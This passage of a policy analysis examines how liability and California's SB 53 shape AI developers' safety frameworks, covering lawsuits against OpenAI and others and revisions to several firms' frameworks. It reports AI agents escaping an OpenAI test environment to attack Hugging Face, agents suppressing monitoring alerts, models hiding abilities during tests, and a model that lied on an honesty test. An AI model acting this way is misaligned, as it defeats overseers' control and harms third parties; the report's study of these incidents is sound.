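A company can also reduce its exposure by learning less about its products. Ramakrishnan argues that companies with potentially dangerous products often have reasons not to test them and, if they do find a risk, not to study it further or tell anyone. Much of this incentive comes from the market, since bad test results can damage a company's reputation, but the threat of lawsuits adds to it. Test records may help an injured person prove that the product caused the injury. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, an extra payment meant to punish the defendant.

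The same records can help the company. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer may cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care, and developers do. OpenAI, for instance, answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by saying that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage testing. In the example, if the company's own records doubled its payment after a slip from 40 to 80, it would drop its promise once *q* exceeded 0.0625, half the earlier figure. But if testing also cut the chance of a slip from 0.2 to 0.05, the promise would cost 29 before the expense of testing, compared with 33 for a company that did no testing and paid 40 for each slip.

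Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators can demand tests or disclosure from makers of cars and chemicals, but AI developers are regulated much less strictly. Society also relies heavily on these developers to discover what their models can do, because so much of the expertise is inside their companies. He warns against assuming that they care only about profit, but thinks it just as unwise to assume that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers. He argues from incentives and experience with products such as toxic chemicals, not from measurements of how AI developers have reacted to lawsuits.

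How a developer releases a model can also determine how much evidence exists. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used it. The need to prove causation can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier method of release. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law at least gives them a reason to avoid it too, because a jury may find it careless. Strict liability would remove that counterweight, and evidence of bad conduct would still tend to increase the damages. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI.

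A specific promise to test makes it harder for a developer to stay ignorant, because skipping the test would be a breach it had to explain. This gives a developer that fears what its tests might reveal another reason to leave the promise out of its framework.

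## Which laws and lawsuits already hold AI developers to their own words?

Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can no longer avoid the legal risk of making a promise by staying silent, as the company in the worked example could. States, nonprofits and injured users are also suing developers under older laws against carelessness, deception and public nuisance, and they often quote the developers' own statements as evidence.

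### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessment, security against model theft, its response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The remaining topics are industry standards, internal governance, and how the company updates the framework.

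The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which the Act limits to the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. A developer's promises about conversations with suicidal teenagers, for example, fall outside the Act.

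The Act requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't require an official to approve the change or find the justification convincing. It also doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication. A company that had promised two weeks of outside testing could delete the promise before skipping the testing, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

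With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework. Readers can compare this summary with the original promises, although the developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The Act separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

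The Act's good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no such exception, though the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. A developer that finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline in its framework, as Anthropic did in 2024, would seem to be in violation even if the reason was innocent. The state could still choose not to sue, or could seek only a token penalty.

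Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company under these duties. A single penalty is also small compared with the damages for a disaster, so it gives a developer little reason to rewrite its framework. The same violation could cost the developer far more if an injured person used it in a negligence suit.

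Someone also has to discover the breach. The customers in the worked example couldn't tell whether the company was cheating, but its safety staff probably could. The Act protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to correct it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports.

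### How much the developer still decides

SB 53 sets out topics that a framework must address, but requires almost no specific commitments on them. The developer chooses its thresholds and safeguards, and decides whether crossing a threshold will stop a release. A sentence such as "we consult external experts where appropriate" might be enough to cover outside assessment. The Attorney General could argue that a framework that commits to so little doesn't comply with the Act, but the Act contains no standard for how demanding a developer's approach must be.

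If a developer promises little and then does little, the main legal check on it is ordinary negligence law. AGORA's copy of SB 53 shows that the Act's duties add to those under other laws and don't replace them, so a developer can follow a weak framework, satisfy the Act and still lose a negligence suit. In the terms of the worked example, California keeps the court's own standard and adds a fairly small payment for breaking a promise. This avoids the worst result of a purely self-set standard, but a specific promise still costs a developer slightly more than a vague one.

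New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also builds on frameworks that developers write themselves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, specifies more of what those frameworks contain. Developers who sign it must assess four kinds of risk, including large-scale harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not list, and must normally bring in independent evaluators. Each company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

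In August 2025, while California was still considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) recommended in a letter that the state harmonise its rules with emerging global standards. It said the European code already contained requirements similar to many in the California proposals. The final Act does not exempt companies that follow the European code. It does let state officials accept a federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting safety incidents, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53.

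### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The group claimed that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not added them. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against their intentions in other ways.

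OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over extended periods), and that this model did not meet that condition. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said a passage in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it (Nolan, 2026). The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November 2026, the allegation had apparently led to no public enforcement action.

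SB 53 has no rule for interpreting ambiguous promises. If courts resolve ambiguity in the developer's favor, developers benefit from writing unclearly. In contract disputes, courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and doing the same here would encourage developers to write precisely. But courts tend to be wary of imposing penalties under unclear rules, and a developer that lost such a case could narrow the promise in the next version of its framework.

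If a court decided that the critics had read the framework correctly, the good-faith exception might still protect OpenAI's public claim to be in compliance as an honest and reasonable mistake. It would not protect OpenAI's failure to add the safeguards.

The critics based their allegation on the Preparedness Framework. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, so anyone making a similar allegation now would probably have to point to a broken promise in that document. The timing alone doesn't show that the dispute prompted the change.

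### *California v. OpenAI*

The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), safety experts questioned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

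California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

Only Bonta can seek penalties under SB 53, but the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead cites two older laws, a public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 could still play a part, because California courts let a plaintiff prove an unlawful practice by showing that the defendant violated another statute.

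The state first alleges that OpenAI's general safety assurances were misleading. OpenAI had repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the introduction doesn't identify the policies or mention the Preparedness Framework.

Plaintiffs have a practical reason to lead with general assurances, because a claim of strict control and constant oversight is easier to compare with what happened than a promise in a safety framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties its main promise about High-capability models to deployment. Once a model reaches the more dangerous Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A plaintiff relying on the Critical promise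 would have to show that the experimental models had reached that level, and any other promise would have its own conditions and definitions to meet. A developer that wanted to reduce this kind of legal exposure might do better to cut the reassurances from its blog posts than to change its framework.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised or published about safety. A public nuisance is conduct that affects a whole community or many people at once. California argues that society gains too little from unsafe testing to justify the danger to everyone who depends on the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

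California is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. At that rate, a defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum under SB 53 for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a business misled, and OpenAI's statements reach a very large audience.

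Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a number Bonta put in his public statement. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the incidents. Using a company's disclosures as evidence against it gives developers a reason to disclose less, but this accusation suggests that withholding information also carries legal risk, at least once an investigation has begun.

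OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical reports and stronger safeguards. Its spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This resembles a defence based on industry custom, which might help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because other labs' problems don't make OpenAI's assurances true. By mid-November no court had ruled on either of the state's claims.

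### Warnings as evidence

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business four days before California sued. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies broke the same competition statute and ask the court to block the companies' development of AI models.

The nonprofits argue that the companies knew they could not reliably control their systems. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders, such as Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes.

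A company can't avoid this argument by weakening its promises, because the argument relies on its warnings. The company would have to warn people less, and the public would lose information it has reason to want. The remarks are less useful for proving that particular conduct was careless, because somebody can believe that AI is dangerous and still take every sensible precaution in a given test. Another obstacle for the nonprofits is that the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The case was only days old in mid-November, and the companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

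Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleged that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company, hid serious risks and deceived the public about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, and its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

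Plaintiffs can quote a published assurance on the day they file, before they have seen any internal documents, which helps explain why they favor public statements. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges what OpenAI said in public from the office's own knowledge, but every other fact only on "information and belief".

The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by the time California filed its case. The states allege that the chatbot has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. These suits concern harm to individual users, most of which would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

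### Testing and policies in the suits by users

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in San Francisco, brings claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. It alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of the model GPT-4o to launch it sooner, and later loosened its written rules on how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide.

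OpenAI uses the same kinds of evidence in its defence. It points to its testing before release and to its usage policies, which it says Adam broke. The usage policies bind the user, so they are some evidence of what OpenAI told him but not of how carefully it designed the product.

The parents' allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules goes beyond the streetcar cases, in which the injured person complained that an employee had broken a rule. The parents can argue that the earlier version shows OpenAI knew of the danger and had a workable precaution. OpenAI could answer that the old rule served users badly, for instance by ending conversations with people who needed help. If juries treat loosening a rule as damning, companies will hesitate to do it, which may protect users. But companies may also hesitate to try a strict rule that they might later want to relax.

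Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in another user's suit, includes a claim of negligent undertaking against OpenAI and Altman, which depends more directly on what the company undertook to do. Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care, even if they had no prior duty to protect them. The volunteer is generally liable only if the carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on the protection, or the volunteer had taken over a duty that someone else owed.

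A user can show reliance more easily than a stranger can. Someone who kept using ChatGPT because of OpenAI's safety assurances comes close to Justice Mitchell's exception in *Fonda* for people who had counted on a rule. A hospital patient who had never heard of the company would probably have to show that its careless undertaking made the danger worse than if it had done nothing. That is hard when the company skipped an extra test it had promised. The doctrine therefore gives a developer some reason to be cautious about what it tells its customers, but much less reason to withdraw a promise meant mainly to protect everyone else.

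## Have AI developers weakened their frameworks, and is legal exposure the cause?

Developers have weakened several of their promises since the start of 2025 and strengthened others. No developer has given liability as its reason for weakening a promise. The biggest change was Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause development, which unworkable thresholds and competition explain better than legal exposure does. There is more reason to suspect that legal caution influenced some smaller wording changes and the decision to keep legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents.

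### How much the frameworks promise

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another for everything else, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

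The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where companies could draw on long experience in banking and aviation.

The 54 per cent is some evidence that companies choose to promise as little as they do. Fear of liability doesn't rule out specific promises altogether, since companies made the ones behind that figure. But those promises came from different companies, and a promise is easier to make for a company that is unlikely to have to act on it. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, for example, commits to annual external audits of its compliance. SaferAI helped G42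 write its framework, which came third. The researchers suggest that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they have written.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a careful company whose lawyers had cut its framework to a page would score worse than a careless one with a well-written framework. The SaferAI researchers accept that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

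### Revisions at xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Two developers revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were working, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In the August 2025 version, it says only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also replaced a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement with "we may notify", and dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

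The August version did contain one firm limit. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher explains that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. OpenAI gave a similar answer in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so a developer can read an inconvenient promise narrowly instead of rewriting it.

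Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In the second version, an AI system would reach one threshold if it could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The third version compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no number. The company had promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, but now says it may update them if it thinks this is necessary. The second version named three internal councils that could be responsible for decisions, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function".

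The third version also covers more than the second, adding the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. Google DeepMind's framework is now the only one of the twelve to cover all four areas of risk the SaferAI researchers looked for.

OpenAI's revisions also weakened some parts of its framework and strengthened others. Its first framework, published in December 2023, set up a staff group to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the researchers found no such commitment in the April 2025 version. But the later version distinguishes several ways a model might escape human control, including by hiding its abilities during tests.

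Nobody outside these companies can tell how far their practices changed along with the text.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". People understood this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

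The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. According to GovAI, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. The original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", so the company had already loosened the pledge once. Many people seem to have missed the footnote. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If anyone brought a deception claim over the pledge, these conversations could matter as much as the footnote.

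GovAI describes several other ways version 3.0 is weaker. Anthropic used to say it would protect its models against theft by hostile states once they reached a certain level of capability, but now it only recommends this to the whole industry. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risks acceptable. It removed both that threshold and the promise. The next threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, is much higher.

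Anthropic kept the protections it had already built, including filters that block help with biological weapons, and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do. The new Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and in them Anthropic must explain why it decided to go ahead. Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to try seriously to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

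GovAI's writers disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they thought it better for a company to admit it would not keep a promise than to leave the promise in place. Anthropic points out that it had never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable future models, and could have escaped the problem by defining them so that they were easy to meet. That would have weakened the policy just as much, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice.

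### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that some of the old commitments made it harder to judge risks honestly.

Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required safeguards that the company had no realistic way of building in time, so it would have had to slow down or stop while its competitors carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

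The pressure is worrying because tests of dangerous capabilities often give no clear result. Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025, when it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence fits either answer and one would be ruinous, even honest people may lean towards the other.

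Karnofsky is defending his own work and his employer's decision, but this part of his account embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable. It is also rare first-hand evidence for a problem that Ramakrishnan raised about liability, that a company may avoid learning about a danger if the knowledge would hurt the company. Here the incentive to avoid knowing came from the company's own policy, not the courts. A legal rule that enforced the policy would have strengthened that incentive, since Anthropic would have risked a penalty as well as embarrassment if it found that a model had crossed a threshold and then didn't pause.

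Karnofsky nonetheless thinks one of Anthropic's commitments worked, because it was ambitious but achievable. The company had committed to making its models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, when people ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. This required cooperation between many teams with other priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. The policy also set requirements for more capable models, which most people took to include security against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements that soon without a pause or something close to one.

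Karnofsky comes closest to Justice Mitchell's argument when he discusses critics who regard any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. He had always thought of the original as a first attempt, and he writes that if he had shared the critics' view of revisions, he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023. Mitchell predicted the same effect, but from damages rather than loss of reputation. Karnofsky is guessing about what he would have done, though Mitchell had less evidence for his prediction.

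### Two documents at Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, its separate document for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025. It was the first major developer to publish such a document, less than two weeks before the Act took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said at the time that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law.

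Gallagher calls the compliance framework, which Anthropic has a legal duty to follow, significantly thinner than the voluntary policy of the time, because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The SaferAI researchers also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive and chose to grade that one. But the compliance framework deals with more kinds of danger, since it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves out.

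When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly" as models improved and competition grew. Two months later it abandoned its best-known commitment, openly and with a long explanation. The Act probably didn't require that openness, because the pledge was in the voluntary document, so another company could remove a similar pledge without announcing or explaining it.

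Keeping two documents protects a developer mainly against penalties for failing to follow its framework. California's Attorney General might argue that a policy about the same catastrophic risks is part of that framework whatever the company calls it, but nobody has tested this argument in court. The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and older laws on negligence and deception could still apply to the voluntary policy. In a negligence case, the company's description of its policy as best practice might help the injured person, because it is close to an admission about what a careful developer does. A court that followed New York's approach might instead exclude the policy as evidence because Anthropic had said parts of it go further than the law.

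### Weighing the causes

If the law were driving the revisions, one would expect them to cluster around new laws.

| Date | Change to a framework | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework | |
| July 2025 | | The European Union publishes its code of practice |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces its draft framework | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
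| September 2025 | Google DeepMind issues its third version | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives its Trust more power over outside reviews | |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal requirements | |

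Several revisions came within weeks of a legal change, but legal changes were so frequent in this period that a revision made on a random date would often have done so too. The wording of the revisions and the reasons companies gave are more informative than the timing.

Competition explains a good deal of the wording. We would expect a developer worried about its rivals to make its promises depend on what they do, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have such provisions. We would also expect it to drop the promises that would slow it down most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate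 the cost. Anthropic had also used competition as an argument for SB 53, claiming that the law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by rolling back their safety commitments, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports. The timing of the changes adds little evidence, since competition was fierce throughout the period.

Anthropic's revision best fits the explanation that its thresholds were unworkable. As a company with this problem would, Anthropic kept the promises it had already fulfilled and gave up the ones it couldn't fulfil, shortly before its models reached the thresholds. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and cites a RAND report which found that the strongest standard of security against state hackers is "currently not possible". But Anthropic could have kept its word by pausing. The thresholds were unworkable only for a company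 determined to keep up with its rivals, so this explanation partly depends on competition.

xAI removed its thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them. This also fits, though xAI gave no reason and may simply have decided that the thresholds in its draft were badly chosen.

Karnofsky says Anthropic wrote version 3.0 mainly because of what it had learned. A company that is learning should tighten some commitments while loosening others, and should be able to say what went wrong. Anthropic has done both. For example, after it met its goal of starting several ambitious security projects, it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. But some of the lessons were not new. The critic who had been told that the policy was binding says he also warned Anthropic employees that they couldn't achieve security against states. Karnofsky doubted from the start that they could, at least if powerful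 AI arrived soon, but thought companies should begin by agreeing on what was desirable. He says he didn't foresee how hard it would be to change the policy later. xAI and Google DeepMind have explained too little for anyone to judge whether they learned anything.

The timing is evidence against legal exposure as the cause of Anthropic's decision. Karnofsky began to argue for the change in February 2025, seven months before California's governor signed SB 53. A company could already have expected such laws, because California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. But by the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, it had a separate document for SB 53, so the pledge added little risk under the Act. Version 3.0 also added promises that are easy to enforce, such as regular Risk Reports. A developer afraid of being caught breaking its word would be unlikely to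 make them, although GovAI notes that SB 53 requires quarterly reports with broadly similar information anyway. Anthropic had endorsed the bill knowing that developers who broke their commitments would, in its words, "face monetary penalties".

Legal caution is a more plausible explanation for some of the small changes elsewhere. Naming three councils takes Google DeepMind almost no effort, so neither competition nor an unworkable threshold explains why it stopped naming them. A lawyer who wanted to leave the company free to use a different committee would have advised this change, but a manager planning a reorganisation might have too. Worry about liability would also explain why xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework, but the company could equally have been correcting a draft it had published in haste.

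The law clearly led the companies to write the separate documents, but it is less clear why they kept their more ambitious promises out of them. The companies say they want to go beyond the law, while Gallagher thinks Anthropic was trying to minimise what it could be held to. Both could be true, because a company that promises more than the law requires has a reason to keep the extra promises out of a document it must follow by law.

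None of these sources attributes the weakening of an existing promise to liability. Neither Karnofsky's post nor Anthropic's announcement mentions it as a reason. Gallagher, who harshly criticizes all four companies she discusses, blames competition and the lack of outside checks. This is only weak evidence that liability played no part, because a company that had cut a promise on its lawyers' advice would have good reason not to say so.

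## What did firms in other fields do when their public promises became enforceable?

After a California court ruled in 2002 that an activist could sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions, the company decided to publish less and blamed the law. No AI developer has given the law as its reason for weakening a promise.

### Nike's missing reports

In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories that mistreated their workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a Californian, then sued Nike on behalf of the state's public. According to *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2003), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, he alleged that Nike had made false statements of fact about its labour practices to keep people buying its products. He relied on California's false advertising law and on its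 Unfair Competition Law, which the state is now using against OpenAI.

A trial court dismissed the suit in 1999. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because it thought Nike was taking part in a public debate, not advertising a product, as the free-speech group FIRE recounts in *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*. The First Amendment protects false statements in a public debate much more than false advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed the decision four to three. It classed Nike's messages as commercial speech because a business had addressed them to a commercial audience and made factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court didn't decide whether the claims were false.

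The ruling departed from the established tests for commercial speech, according to *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008), so Nike's legal exposure rose suddenly. If Kasky had won at trial, the company might have had to give up an unknown amount of its California profits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nike Can't Just Say It, Court Rules*. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling. That September, Nike settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring nonprofit that Nike already belonged to.

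Nike also said it would not publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report and would limit its participation in public events and the media (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case*, 2003). It withheld the 2003 report too, because it believed others could bring similar suits under the same law, according to 3BL Media's *Nike report bites the dust despite Kasky settlement*.

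The threat of lawsuits clearly made Nike quieter, but it is harder to say what the public lost. The case never reached trial, so the missing reports might have contained honest information or more of the claims that Kasky thought were false. Nothing in the settlement suggests that Nike took less care of workers. The $1.5 million came on top of what it already spent on monitoring and similar work, according to the joint announcement, *Nike, Inc. and Kasky Announce Settlement of Kasky v. Nike First Amendment*. In the same announcement, Kasky's lawyer said consumers could judge Nike through public reporting by the Fair Labor Association, which had issued its first public report that June. An outside body could therefore replace some of what Nike no longer published.

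Nike's silence was also temporary. In April 2005, the company published a new report and named more than 700 factories that made its products. California's voters had changed the Unfair Competition Law in November 2004 so that private plaintiffs could sue only if they had lost money or property, which would have stopped a suit like Kasky's. The timing fits Nike's explanation for its silence, although campaigners had also been demanding the names for years.

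Nike had mostly described current conditions in its suppliers' factories, so its case resembles an AI developer's assurances about its monitoring, or its reports on risk, more than a promise to run a particular test. Nike was also free to stop reporting, whereas SB 53 requires large AI developers to keep publishing a framework. But a developer in Nike's position could still stop publishing voluntary research on how its models fail, which is part of what California is citing against OpenAI.

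### Privacy policies

Privacy policies offer evidence from many more companies. In the mid-1990s, American policymakers chose not to regulate most uses of personal data directly. Instead, companies would describe their own practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would police the descriptions for accuracy, as Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Privacy Policies over Time*. The FTC treats a broken privacy promise as deception. For a long time, no federal law required companies to promise much, or even to post a policy, except in areas such as health, finance and children's data.

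Almost all commercial websites had a privacy policy, according to *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016), which suggests that enforcement did not lead companies to say nothing. This wasn't entirely voluntary, because a California law that took effect in 2004 required commercial websites to post a policy, and in practice it worked as a national rule.

Companies could still leave practices out of their privacy policies. Amos and colleagues collected more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites. In 2019, about 26 per cent of the policies mentioned web beacons (small hidden images that track visitors) or related terms. An earlier study had found beacons on about 95 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites. The two figures cover different sets of websites, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many policies omitted a common practice.

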